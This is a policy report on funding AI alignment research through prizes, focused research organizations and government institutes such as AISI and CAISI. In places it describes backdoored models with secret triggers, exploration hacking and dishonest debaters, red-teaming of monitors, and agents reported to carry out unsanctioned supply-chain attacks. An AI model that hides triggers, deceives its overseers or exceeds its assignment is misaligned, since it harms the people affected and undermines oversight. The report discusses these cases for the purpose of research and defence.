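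The prize produced eleven winning tasks, which other researchers quickly tested. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tried the tasks on larger models and found that performance recovered on six of them. Adding one worked example to the prompt removed the steady decline on all eleven. Some of the failures were therefore temporary. The prize was still useful, because a funder learned within months which apparent dangers of scale might go away, and the tasks can still be used to check new models.

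A prize for counterexamples can't show that a method is safe. If a flaw exists and each of ten independent teams has a 20% chance of finding it, there is an 11% chance that all of them miss it. If the teams all use the same technique, that chance could be nearly 80%. The funder should therefore pay extra for a new way of finding flaws, even if it finds only known flaws.

Formal proofs have the opposite strengths. A proof covers every case the theorem describes, and a prize judge needs almost no taste to check it. But the theorem, like the specifications in Safeguarded AI, may leave out what matters. For example, a theorem about how a weaker judge can oversee a stronger system could assume that the weaker judge never makes mistakes. A proof of it would win the prize without making oversight any safer.

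An official can deal with this by first holding a competition to write a precise conjecture. Other researchers would win smaller prizes for showing that the conjecture is trivial or depends on an unrealistic assumption. The large prize would open only after the conjecture had survived for several months, and it would pay the same for a disproof as for a proof. The few people qualified to judge would do most of their work in the first stage, before any team has spent a year on the wrong theorem.

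### Finding planted faults

A funder can also create a fault, hide it in a model and pay whoever finds it. The organizer then knows the true answer, which is otherwise rare in alignment. In early 2026, the trading firm Jane Street did this with a $50,000 prize and three very large language models that each behaved strangely when a prompt contained a secret trigger. tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that about 15 people solved a smaller warm-up model, three fully solved the first large model, and nobody fully solved the other two.

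The organizer has to know the answer in order to check entrants' claims. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026), one entrant's public write-up, claims to solve all three models. But a large model produces many odd outputs, so someone looking for a trigger can easily find a pattern the organizer didn't plant. Even the organizer may not know exactly what activates a trigger. The warm-up trigger was supposed to be the first 15 digits of pi, but it often fired when someone simply mentioned pi.

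The contest also favored people with access to a lot of hardware. Entrants could download the models, but each had 671 billion parameters, far too many to run on an ordinary computer. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports partial progress from studying the weights, after working with prompts and the models' internal activity had failed. If the funder wants methods like this, it should pay for the computing they need.

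Success on planted faults might not carry over to faults that arise by accident. A team may learn to detect traces that deliberate training leaves in the weights, which an accidental fault wouldn't have. Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), a contest to build lie detectors, partly addresses this by giving teams access to a set of models induced to lie in different ways. A government could go further by asking a developer for a model with a real fault whose cause the developer has found but not yet published. Anthropic's discovery of the dataset behind one model's awareness of tests would have been a good case.

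### A prize for $2 million

A planted-fault prize seems the best fit for alignment at the moment, and $2 million would be enough to run one properly:

| When | Who gets paid | Payment | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 teams | $50,000 of compute each | Pass a short qualifying task |
| Month 3 | The best five | $100,000 each | Publish their methods so far |
| Month 9 | The best three | $250,000, $150,000 and $100,000 | Release their code and explain what they found |

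If the teams are equally good, each has expected winnings of $50,000 in cash, the same as with a 5% chance at $1 million. But they don't have to pay for computing, and half the cash arrives after three months. Everyone can also use the methods that the best five teams publish, so the other 15 can keep competing without repeating that work.

The organizers would need perhaps twelve models, six with planted faults and six without. If a correct answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, a team that calls every model faulty scores zero. Different groups should plant the faults, so that entrants can't win by learning one group's habits. Another group should check beforehand that each trigger works as intended. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that Jane Street used 20,000 hours of processor time for its three large models. At an assumed $2 an hour, six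 such models would add about $80,000 to the cost.

In the last month of the contest, the finalists should also try their methods on a model with a real fault. If methods that find most of the planted faults miss the real one, the government should change the planted faults before it pays for a second contest.

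## Setting up a focused research organization

The winners of a planted-fault contest would produce research code that someone would have to turn into software other laboratories can rely on. That is a typical job for a focused research organization (FRO), a non-profit whose full-time team builds one product and hands it over after a fixed term.

Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research in 2021 to create focused research organizations (FROs), and had launched almost a dozen by 2025. They explain in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (2025) that they looked for projects that 10 to 30 full-time employees could finish in three to seven years for $20–50 million. One of their FROs, E11 Bio, is trying to cut the cost of mapping the brain's wiring by a factor of 100.

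The founders of a focused research organization (FRO) start from a missing tool or dataset and ask why no university, company or government laboratory will build it. If one of them could, the project doesn't need an FRO. The founders also plan their exit from the beginning, including whether the product should go to a permanent foundation, a government body or a company.

Few scientists will design a 20-person organization unless somebody has offered to pay for one, so a government has to announce the money first. Convergent and ARIA did this with an open call for FROs in areas that included mathematics for safe AI. The call drew nearly 100 applications, and five founding teams won places in a six-month residency to work out their plans.

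Most of what we know about focused research organizations (FROs) comes from the people who run them. The first FROs were only reaching the end of their terms in 2025, so it is too early to say how many of their products will last.

### The Lean FRO

The FRO whose work is closest to alignment is probably the one that develops Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. In Lean, as in Safeguarded AI, a small trusted program checks every step of a proof.

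Leonardo de Moura created Lean in 2013 at Microsoft Research. Leading mathematicians had praised it by 2023, but it still needed years of work on speed, automation and ease of use, the kind of work universities don't reward. The FRO began in July 2023 with a five-year mission, according to Convergent Research's *Lean FRO*.

Lean FRO's known funding is modest. The Sloan Foundation's grant record *Convergent Research* lists $1,967,868 for 2023. The financier Alex Gerko later gave $5 million, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*. Harmonic, whose AI model relies on Lean, announced another $300,000 in *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO*. These gifts come to about $7.3 million, but the total must be higher because at least two other foundations also contribute. A 2025 presentation by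 a Lean FRO engineer named about 20 team members. If each costs $200,000 a year, five years would cost $20 million, at the bottom of Convergent's range.

*The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the team published 12 releases in 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI used Lean to check what the company calls a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The proof is hundreds of thousands of lines long. De Moura said in an interview with Superinteressante (*Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*) that other users had also checked the proof with verifiers they built themselves, and that it passed. Mathematicians still disagree about whether the theorem answers the original question. Lean can't settle that, for the same reason that a proof can't show that a safety specification is complete.

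Lean already had a working prototype, devoted users and a proven leader when its FRO began, so its success is weaker evidence for FROs than it seems. It shows that an FRO can improve a promising tool, which is easier than inventing one.

Its exit also hasn't happened yet, since the five years run to mid-2028. The plan in 2023 was to spin out a non-profit Lean Foundation. That step isn't in the roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027, although an official who had funded the project would want the work to start at least a year before the money ends.

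Lean FRO's roadmap shows how quickly an FRO's plans can go out of date. The organization switched from yearly to six-month plans because its field was changing too fast. It also decided not to build a debugger, which users often ask for, because AI agents are already good at finding bugs. De Moura says nobody imagined in 2023 that Lean would be useful for AI. Three years later, AI-written proofs account for much of the use of some features, and the team is rewriting error messages and documentation to work for agents as well as people.

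### NSF X-Labs

The United States now has a government program for organizations of this type. Caleb Watney of the think tank IFP had proposed a model called "X-Labs", in which "X02" awards would pay for projects much like FROs and "X03" awards would pay for incubators like Convergent that find, launch and supervise them. NSF (2025) announced its own version as Tech Labs and later renamed it X-Labs.

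NSF plans to spend $1.5 billion over about a decade, through flexible agreements called other transactions. A team can get up to $1.5 million for a planning phase of 9 to 12 months. If NSF then approves the team, it can get up to $50 million a year for 24 to 36 months. A team that gets the maximum would cost $100–150 million, several times as much as a typical focused research organization, and the whole budget would pay for only 10 to 15 teams at that level.

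The planning phase is the part most worth copying. Suppose an FRO costs $30 million and 30% of the proposed ones would succeed. Without a planning phase, the government spends $100 million per success. Now suppose that $1.5 million of planning exposes 70% of the projects that would have failed and stops none of the good ones. The government then pays in full for only 51% of the projects:

cost per success = ($1.5m + 0.51 × $30m) ÷ 0.3 = $56m

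Under these assumptions, planning saves more money than it costs if it exposes more than about 7% of the projects that would have failed. Paying teams to plan is also fairer than ARIA's search for an £18 million non-profit, where most applicants worked at their own expense. But AI changes so quickly that a team could easily finish its nine-month plan after the need for it has gone.

NSF has announced five topics:

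- Scientific Instrumentation for Sensing and Imaging (May 2026)
- Quantum Systems: Interconnects and Integrated Photonics (May 2026)
- Super Intelligence for Physical Systems (September 2026)
- From Sequence to Function (September 2026)
- Computation at the Limit of Physics (September 2026)

None of the titles mentions AI safety. A team might be able to fit some safety work into the third topic, but it would compete with teams that want to make such systems more capable. In September, NSF asked for suggestions for further topics, so CAISI or DARPA could propose one on alignment. As of 3 December 2026, NSF's program page listed no winning teams.

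An alignment topic would also need a different end goal. NSF wants its teams to produce "commercially viable platforms ready for private investment". This makes sense for quantum hardware, but much alignment research has no buyer. A team that has to attract investors might drop a free auditing tool and build a product for companies that want to deploy AI faster.

### Resolution and the case for a larger organization

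Geoffrey Irving has left his job as AISI's chief scientist and is now co-founder and chief scientist of Resolution, a non-profit that brings together people from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving wrote that he was leaving for family reasons and would continue to advise the institute. (How governments can keep such people is a separate problem.)

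The organization launched as Sequent in June 2026, according to *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026). It changed its name two weeks later because a formal-verification start-up was already using that name (*Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*).

Resolution's founders think that the experiments AI developers run on today's models can't give enough confidence about superhuman ones. They want theory that explains when good behavior in training will carry over to situations nobody can test. Since they don't know which theory will work, they plan to pursue several and to grow to 40–80 full-time staff within two years. A handful of research directors will each control the direction, hiring and culture of one area and report to Irving.

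Resolution shares an FRO's full-time staff and non-profit status but little else:

| | FRO | NSF X-Lab | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | One tool, dataset or method | A platform technology in a topic that NSF chose | Several lines of alignment research |
| Money | $20–50 million in total | Up to $1.5 million, then up to $50 million a year | Up to $160 million so far |
| Life | Three to seven years | About three to four years | No end date announced |
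| What comes next | A foundation, government body or company takes over | Private investment | More fundraising and growth |

The founders' best argument for one large organization is that the research areas depend on each other. For example, a theorist might prove that two AI systems debating in front of a weaker judge will behave honestly once they reach a stable state. The proof is useless if ordinary training never reaches that state, and learning theorists could find out whether it does. If the two groups work in different places and share results every six months, they will do so only six times in three years. A large organization can also afford security that a 20-person FRO might not, and developers may require that security before they share their best models.

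Resolution plans to rely heavily on AI agents. Irving told 80,000 Hours that theory should be easier to automate than experiments because a program can check a proof. This is plausible for proofs, but the dispute over Navier–Stokes shows how much people still have to judge. Resolution concedes that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that today's models are worse at this than the best researchers.

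The organization's size is also a risk. Its planned staff would equal 6–13% of the technical safety researchers in the 2025 count. It plans to hire experienced people, not beginners who need much mentoring, so it will draw on the field's scarcest group without training many replacements. The directors' autonomy helps preserve different views, but Irving still supervises them all. If he and the directors share a blind spot, it could affect every project.

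Coefficient Giving, the only funder so far, confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. Of the $160 million, $108 million is a base amount and $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. Holding back a third is sensible because nobody knows how many good people Resolution can find. However, Resolution describes these conditions only in terms of staff and computing, and an organization can hire 80 people without learning anything important. A government making a similar grant should also hold an outside review after about 18 months. The reviewers could ask which approaches the directors have abandoned and why, since directors who never abandon an approach aren't really testing their ideas.

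### Which alignment problems fit an FRO

A focused research organization makes sense when engineers know roughly what to build, several groups would use it, and AI developers are unlikely to release it themselves.

Verification tools are the best fit for a focused research organization. Lean FRO is already building software that helps outside teams prove that real programs meet their specifications. ARIA's Safeguarded AI tools could be next, because they still need somebody to maintain them after 2027. A government could pay for a small team to choose the most useful of these tools, make them reliable and find an organization to maintain them permanently. This would repeat what worked with Lean, which had a prototype before it had a focused research organization. The team should include people who audit specifications. Lean FRO's Palomar project is a useful model for this, because it publishes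 the exact statement that each proof establishes, along with reviewers' comments.

Interpretability research also needs shared infrastructure. Researchers who want to see what happens inside a very large model need software that spreads the model over many processors, records its internal activity and lets them change parts of it. Few university groups can maintain such software. AI developers have internal tools, but other researchers can't count on getting access to them. An FRO could build and run a shared system for four years for $30 million, with annual costs of $300,000 for each of 15 staff and $3 million for computing.

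Shared datasets are a less certain fit for an FRO. A library of models with planted faults would help prize organizers, university groups and AISI compare detection methods. But a collection built on 2026 models might be of little interest by 2028, so the FRO should build a reliable way of producing such models and release a new set whenever the leading open models change.

One of the five teams in the ARIA residency proposed an FRO for hardware-enabled governance, which means building features into chips or computers so that outsiders can check or limit their use for AI. The product is clear, and a chip company has little reason to build it alone. But it would help governments enforce rules, so an official should not count it as alignment research. Convergent is also exploring what FROs could do to help control AI systems.

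The theory of overseeing more capable systems doesn't fit the FRO model. Irving describes an experiment at OpenAI in which Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Whenever the dishonest debater found a way to win, the researchers changed the rules to prevent it. They got stuck when the dishonest debater gave an argument so long and complicated that neither side could find the mistake in it, and the judge had no good reason to reject it. Irving says nobody has a good solution to this yet. An FRO set up to build a debate tool might have met its early milestones, then spent the rest of its money on a problem that more engineers couldn't solve. Theorists with open grants can drop the question for a year and come back to it, and a large organization such as Resolution can move people to another approach.

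ARIA planned and then cancelled an £18 million non-profit that, like an FRO, would have had a full-time team and a large budget, but would have covered a whole research area instead of one product. To avoid a similar reversal, an official considering funding an FRO should first ask engineers at AI developers which parts of its product they expect to have within two years and whether they would release those parts.

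### Choosing the product, the users and the board

Convergent's experience suggests that a fixed goal works better than a fixed plan. It first modeled its milestones on DARPA's and set specific targets years ahead, but found that nobody could forecast the right ones. Its FROs now keep one long-term aim, set a few points at which they might abandon the project, and revise their near-term goals several times a year. Alignment FROs need this flexibility even more. De Moura recalls that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had planned to spend five years putting the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and that AI did the work in 11 days. An FRO with a contract to deliver that proof in year five would have had to renegotiate or continue pointless work.

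Marblestone and Gamick advise focused research organizations to secure most of their money at the start, because raising more midway distracts a fast-moving team. A government can approve the full budget at once but release the later part only after a go/no-go decision. The founders then know the money exists and don't have to look for other donors in year two.

The lack of a user for the finished work is harder to fix late in a project. Each Convergent FRO has a committee of experts who help it find people to adopt its work, and some FROs have partnered early with the organizations that will distribute their work. Even enthusiastic users may not pay enough to keep a tool going. Harmonic's $300,000 would cover the assumed cost of Lean FRO's team for about four weeks.

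The most important users of alignment tools are often AI developers, whose software outsiders can't see. A tool that works on open models may need months of changes before it runs on a developer's models. An FRO should find two users before it gets its full budget, and have them test a rough version within six months. If a developer wants the tool, it can assign an engineer to the project. If no developer wants it, the FRO should build for universities and AISI and not assume that developers will adopt the tool later.

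Founders can also steer a shared tool toward their own research. In a 2024 listing, Lean FRO's board members were Marblestone, de Moura and the logician Jeremy Avigad. De Moura leads the technical work and has a senior job at Amazon Web Services, which helps fund Convergent Research. But a strong founder may help Lean, since thousands of technical choices have to fit together and users soon notice the bad ones.

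It is riskier in a field where researchers disagree about what the tool should do. Suppose the founder of an interpretability FRO believes in one way of breaking a model's activity into understandable parts. The team could build the software around that method, and researchers who prefer another would find the software slow or impossible to use. This could happen without anyone on the team intending it, because the founder will naturally hire people who share the belief.

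A government can give most board seats to people outside the founder's group, and let at least one research team with a rival method test the software before each go/no-go decision. Convergent sits on its FROs' boards and helps replace executives when necessary, so a government that funds FROs directly needs someone to do this. The government should also require an open license from the first release, so that researchers who disagree with the founder can build their own version of the software.

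## Doing the research inside government

Focused research organizations build tools that anyone can use, but some alignment research can't be that open because it depends on information that developers will show to a government without publishing it. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute described how its Control Red Team attacks the monitors that AI companies use internally to catch misbehaving models. Companies would not share the details of those monitors with 60 grantees.

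### What a grant can't buy

The institute can also test models before their public release, while a university group would have to wait. In November 2025 the institute reported on tests for misalignment in an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5, and in April 2026 it described how it tests whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

AISI claims "privileged access" to how companies develop their models, but its researchers don't receive information about how the top models are trained, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Both could be true if companies explain their general approach but withhold the data. In that case AISI, like a university group, probably couldn't have traced Opus 4.5's awareness of tests to its cause.

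In-house staff can also work fast enough to affect a release. A grant that takes six months to arrive can't help with a model that comes out in three weeks. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to a government statement in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. On 28 September AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The release had begun by then, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI changed anything because of AISI's work.

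The least obvious benefit of in-house research is better grants. People who have tried to solve a problem are better at judging whether someone else's plan for it makes sense. AISI's researchers shortlisted the Alignment Project's proposals. Under the selection formula, raising their accuracy from 0.2 to 0.3 would increase the expected gain by half. Ten researchers might cost £2 million a year, which is cheap if they make a £27 million fund noticeably better.

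### How AISI's alignment team works

AISI began with a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In a spring 2025 talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau described AISI's alignment team as a new team that would both do alignment research and fund it.

The team's agenda, which the AI Security Institute published in May 2025, connects the two jobs. Staff sketch a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, based on a promising alignment method. They look for steps in the argument that nobody can yet support, turn those gaps into problems that a mathematician or computer scientist would recognize, and fund outsiders to solve them. The team thought the existing problems alone held enough work for ten times as many alignment theorists.

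Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, wrote the first full example. They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might fake its results. The company trains it through debate, in which a second AI system points out flaws in its answers and a person judges. To argue that the agent is safe, the company has to defend four claims:

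1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent won't become much less honest once it is in use.
4. The company can tolerate a few errors.

The first claim fails if the agent engages in exploration hacking, deliberately avoiding certain behavior during training so that training can't reinforce it. The second fails if a dishonest debater can win with an argument too complicated to check, as happened in Beth Barnes's experiments at OpenAI. It also fails if the human judges are wrong in ways a debater can exploit.

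The fourth claim is harder than it looks. If the theory guarantees that the agent is honest 99.9% of the time, the agent could still give ten dishonest answers in 10,000 decisions. These might do little harm if scattered at random, but a capable model could save them for the experiments that decide whether its successor is safe. The team acknowledges this problem, and the AI Security Institute limits its main conclusion to low-stakes settings.

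The AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Team* collects the agenda and two later pieces of work that address gaps in the second claim. In prover-estimator debate, one AI system, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. The prover then picks a claim and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the game continues on that claim. The estimator never has to find the one broken step in a long argument. Under certain assumptions, an honest player can win without far more computing power than its opponent. One assumption is that the answer doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities, and nobody knows how often that holds for real research questions.

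The other piece deals with mistakes by the human judges. The team assumes that people are wrong on some small, unknown share of questions, rather than that their errors are random and cancel out. It then looks for a debate procedure that checks whether errors on that share could change the result, and reports uncertainty if they could. In a simplified version, 1,000 human judgments decide an answer by majority, and up to 1% of them may be wrong. Changing ten judgments could reverse a result of 507 to 493, so the procedure would report uncertainty, but a result of 600 to 400 would stand because the majority would still be at least 590 to 410.

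The team's work has produced a better list of problems. It doesn't show that debate works on a real superhuman system, and the team says it is far from a safety case built on such guarantees. A reader who didn't expect debate to succeed still thought the list would be broadly useful, which is a good sign because the field's favorite method could easily turn out to be wrong. The work needed very little secret information, so the team could probably have done most of it at a university.

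### The budget and the extra £120 million

The AI Security Institute says its budget is £66 million a year. It has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. These figures cover everything it does, including work on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and how AI influences people. In June 2025 the government assigned it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

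On 24 October 2026 the government announced another £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the money is for testing new AI systems, researching their capabilities and risks, and developing technical standards. It doesn't mention alignment or say how many years the money covers. If spread over three years, the money would raise AISI's budget by about 60%.

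The £120 million could therefore help alignment research a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how much of it goes to the alignment team. A tenth of it, £12 million, would pay for 15 more researchers for four years, assuming each costs £200,000 a year. An official who wants this should get the alignment share written into the budget, because testing and standards work, unlike alignment theory, have deadlines.

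At least one urgent job, investigating incidents in which AI agents act without permission, may go to another body. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the same budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to do this work.

### A year of departures

Most of the people who ran AISI at the start of 2026 had left or changed jobs by the end of September:

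| | Start of 2026 | End of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Director | Adam Beaumont (interim) | Henry de Zoete |
| Chief scientist | Geoffrey Irving | Irving at Resolution, still advising AISI |
| Chief technology officer | Jade Leung | Leung stepping back to become vice-chair |
| Parent department | Science, Innovation and Technology | Cabinet Office |

UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that De Zoete had advised the government on AI and helped set up the institute. The new chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell, provides more continuity on research because he had led AISI's technical research and evaluation teams, according to his government biography, *Nate Burnikell*. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes Leung's move to personal circumstances.

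The alignment team suffered most, because Irving and some of its other researchers left for Resolution. The departures may also help explain why the Alignment Project's second round didn't happen, because a fund that relies on a few experts to read proposals is hard to run after they leave.

The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) work has moved toward incidents and standards. In October the government asked it to help develop ways of containing AI agents that act without permission. In November, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the prime minister promised that AISI would publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, and offered other countries AISI's help. The only vacancy AISI listed under alignment in October was for someone to lead work on modeling and reducing the risks of AI agents. That work sounds closer to current systems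 than the theory of debate does.

AISI's leaders still believe there is a long-term problem, and they made a strong case for alignment research just after the institute had lost much of its alignment team. In a letter to the prime minister that month, they wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

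### CAISI and the national laboratories

The American counterpart, CAISI, is much smaller. The New York Times gives its 2026 budget as about $10 million, roughly a ninth of AISI's. CAISI's job is to develop technical standards, test advanced models and assess cybersecurity risks, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. It also describes its purpose as "testing and collaborative research", but the work it is known for is testing. It has examined OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities such as hacking, and published assessments of Chinese open models. (AI Forge's website was calling it CAISSI by November 2026.)

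CAISI is connected to alignment research mainly through its partnership in AI Forge, where universities do the work. The United States therefore does its testing in-house and buys most of its alignment research from outside government. This division is reasonable, but it leaves CAISI with little experience of the research it helps to commission.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns left within a week in 2026, after the White House realized that he had worked at Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*. Chris Fall then lasted three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, quotes no official reason but reports that the department had always seen the appointment as temporary. The head of NIST took over for the time being. In July the White House left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, its new program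 for coordinating reports of security flaws.

The Department of Energy's national laboratories have resources that CAISI lacks, including some of the world's fastest supercomputers and thousands of people with security clearances. One of the supercomputers, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, runs classified calculations for the nuclear stockpile. Some laboratories already work on AI security. Oak Ridge opened a Center for AI Security Research in 2023, and the agency in charge of the weapons laboratories helped Anthropic build a filter for dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. Neither project is alignment research, and the department's Genesis Mission is about using AI for science.

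Interpretability research on very large open models would suit a national laboratory. Few university groups can run models as large as those in Jane Street's contest, but a laboratory could give visiting researchers the processors and engineers to study them. Research on models that hide dangerous abilities in weapons science would suit a laboratory even better, because checking the answers requires a security clearance and specialist knowledge. But AI Forge doesn't let national laboratories take part, so another program would have to fund this work.

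### Secrecy, politics and access

AISI keeps a lot of its research private, sharing it only with certain companies and parts of government, so outsiders can't check that work or build on it. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a description of how to defeat a company's monitors would help attackers. AISI does publish some embarrassing results. In 2026 it disclosed that agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations, and it later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack. A government can reduce the problem by agreeing with each developer, before a test starts, on what it may publish and when. By default, it should publish the method and withhold only details that would help an attacker or reveal a company's secrets.

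Political changes are harder to prevent. The British government abolished AISI's parent department in July 2026, and Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports AISI chair Ian Hogarth's warning that civil servants leave when governments reorganize at random. The move also put AISI closer to the prime minister, who cited its letter in Parliament four months later, and its budget grew. The change protects AISI's funding, but a research team that close to the prime minister will get more urgent requests, which may take up its time.

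AISI depends on companies for access to their models and can lose that access, because it has no regulatory power to require it. In September 2026, President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until testing in the United States was complete, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. Around the same time, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to LBC. AISI had resumed testing by 12 October, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

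A more common worry is that a team will go easy on a company whose goodwill it needs. The evidence so far is mildly reassuring. The New York Times reports that AISI found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, and companies kept working with it. Still, outsiders can't see which tests AISI decided not to run.

Open models are a partial backup for closed ones. AISI found in July 2026 that two recent open models did about as well on cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. That delay makes open models unsuitable for pre-release tests, but it hardly matters for a two-year research project. Researchers can also look inside an open model and retrain it, which a company may not allow with its closed models.

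### When testing takes over

Urgent testing is probably the biggest threat to long-term research in government. Suppose developers release six major models a year and each takes an alignment researcher four weeks to test. Testing then takes up 24 of the researcher's 46 or so working weeks, and the remaining weeks are split into periods too short for work on a hard theoretical problem.

AISI's blog is consistent with this worry. Judging by their titles and summaries, none of its 23 posts from May to October 2026 presents new theory about debate or similar methods, and most are about tests, testing tools, incidents and partnerships. But the blog isn't a complete record, since the alignment team has published much of its work elsewhere. The theorists' departures could also explain the lack of new theory just as well as testing does.

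Testing shows researchers which problems are real. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cybersecurity evaluations. A theorist working alone might have treated such cheating as a remote possibility. But such findings only help if someone has time to study the cause after the test. The head of an in-house alignment team should therefore be able to refuse testing requests once they take up, say, a quarter of the team's time. If ministers won't accept that limit, they should fund the long-term work outside government.

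### What to keep in-house

The government should do a piece of research itself if the work requires access that outsiders can't get, or if officials need the answer before a model is released. It should pay outsiders to do the rest, but keep enough ordinary research in-house for its staff to stay good at judging proposals. Many projects need both government and outside researchers, so it often makes sense to split them by stage.

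AISI's incident with Mythos 5 would be a good test of this rule. The full transcripts involve real victims and a company's model, so outsiders can't simply have them. But the question of why an agent goes beyond its assignment is a general one, and answering it properly could take years. With £3 million over two years, the work could look like this:

| Months | Who | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | AISI | Read the transcripts, remove anything that identifies victims, and publish the likely causes |
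| 4–18 | Three university groups | Reproduce the behavior in open models, in simulation, and test ways to prevent it |
| 19–24 | AISI | Try the best methods on an unreleased model |

Three AISI researchers at £200,000 a year each would cost £1.2 million over two years. Three grants of £450,000, the Alignment Project's average, would cost £1.35 million, which leaves £450,000 for computing. The AISI researchers would spend the middle 15 months advising the university groups and running some of the same experiments themselves, so that they can tell a real fix from one that works only on a particular model.

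Before it awards the grants, AISI should get the developer to agree in writing to the last stage. If the developer backs out, AISI can use the newest open model instead and report that the methods remain untested on the system that caused the incident.

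## Recruiting program managers and researchers who understand alignment

A project like the one on Mythos 5 needs staff who can tell a real fix from a narrow one, and every funding mechanism needs somebody with similar judgment. A program manager decides what to pursue, a grant officer judges other people's proposals, and a researcher does the work. Someone can be excellent at one job and poor at another, so a government should advertise each job and test its candidates separately.

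### Three jobs

A program manager needs good judgment across a whole area of research and the willingness to end work they started. ARIA, which gives each program about £50 million, looks for people with deep expertise in at least one field who can make difficult decisions. In its 2026 advertisement, ARIA also asked for the judgment to see where AI could remove bottlenecks in technical fields, which it had not asked for in its 2024 advertisement. That judgment matters because AI progress can make a plan outdated before work begins, as happened to the £18 million machine-learning plan in ARIA's Safeguarded AI program.

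A grant officer has to judge proposals on many subjects they have never worked on. They don't need to do original research, but they need to have read enough alignment research to notice when an applicant has relabelled an old project as alignment. ARIA's nearest equivalent is the technical specialist, who assesses a program's direction and recommends changes. According to ARIA's *Become a Technical Specialist*, the specialist reports to the programme director. That makes it awkward for a specialist to say that the director's thesis is failing, so a government copying the role should let specialists take such concerns to someone else.

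The AI Security Institute (AISI) job posting *Control Red Team*, which closed in September 2026, is a good model for recruiting researchers. AISI wants people who can explain what an experiment does and doesn't show about safety, and treats a computer science degree or a first-author paper as welcome but optional. It also requires strong software engineering, which makes sense for a team that attacks monitors. That requirement would exclude many mathematicians who could work on oversight theory, so AISI should recruit theorists separately. Non-profits want many of the same people. FAR.AI, which has more than 30 staff, lists scoping research directions as a scientist's first duty in its *Research Scientist* posting.

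### What the jobs pay

AISI can offer its researchers up to £145,000 because it exempts these jobs from the civil service's usual pay framework for digital and data staff. At the top level, researchers get a base salary of £74,605 plus a "technical allowance" of £70,395. AISI also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension, or about £21,600 a year at that level. It used the same exemption in 2025 for a manager on its alignment team, according to the AI Security Institute's *Research Manager Alignment*.

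ARIA pays all incoming programme directors the same so that people from universities and companies feel like equals, but its job advertisements don't state the amount. ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26* lists pay for the agency as a whole and a basic pension contribution of only 5%.

Ordinary American government jobs are less flexible. iHireInsurance's *R&D Program Manager*, a copy of a June 2026 federal vacancy near Washington, lists pay at GS-15, the top grade of the General Schedule. The agency also planned to stop accepting applications once it had received 25, which is a poor way to find someone with rare judgment. NIST is in the same area, so a senior CAISI job on the General Schedule would probably pay about the same.

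Some agencies can pay much more. The director of ARPA-H, which applies the ARPA model to health, can set base pay as high as the president's salary (Government Executive, 2025). Supporting staff earn less, judging by job postings from ARIA (*Technical Specialist*, 2025, for an immunology program) and DARPA (*CONTRACT SPECIALIST Job in Arlington, VA*, 2025).

| Job | Yearly pay |
|---|---|
| AISI researcher (2026) | £65,000–£145,000 |
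| ARIA technical specialist (2025) | About £68,000, £85,000 or £99,000 |
| ARIA employee, median and upper quartile (2025–26) | £92,925 and £140,000 |
| DARPA contracting officer (2025) | $142,488–$185,234 |
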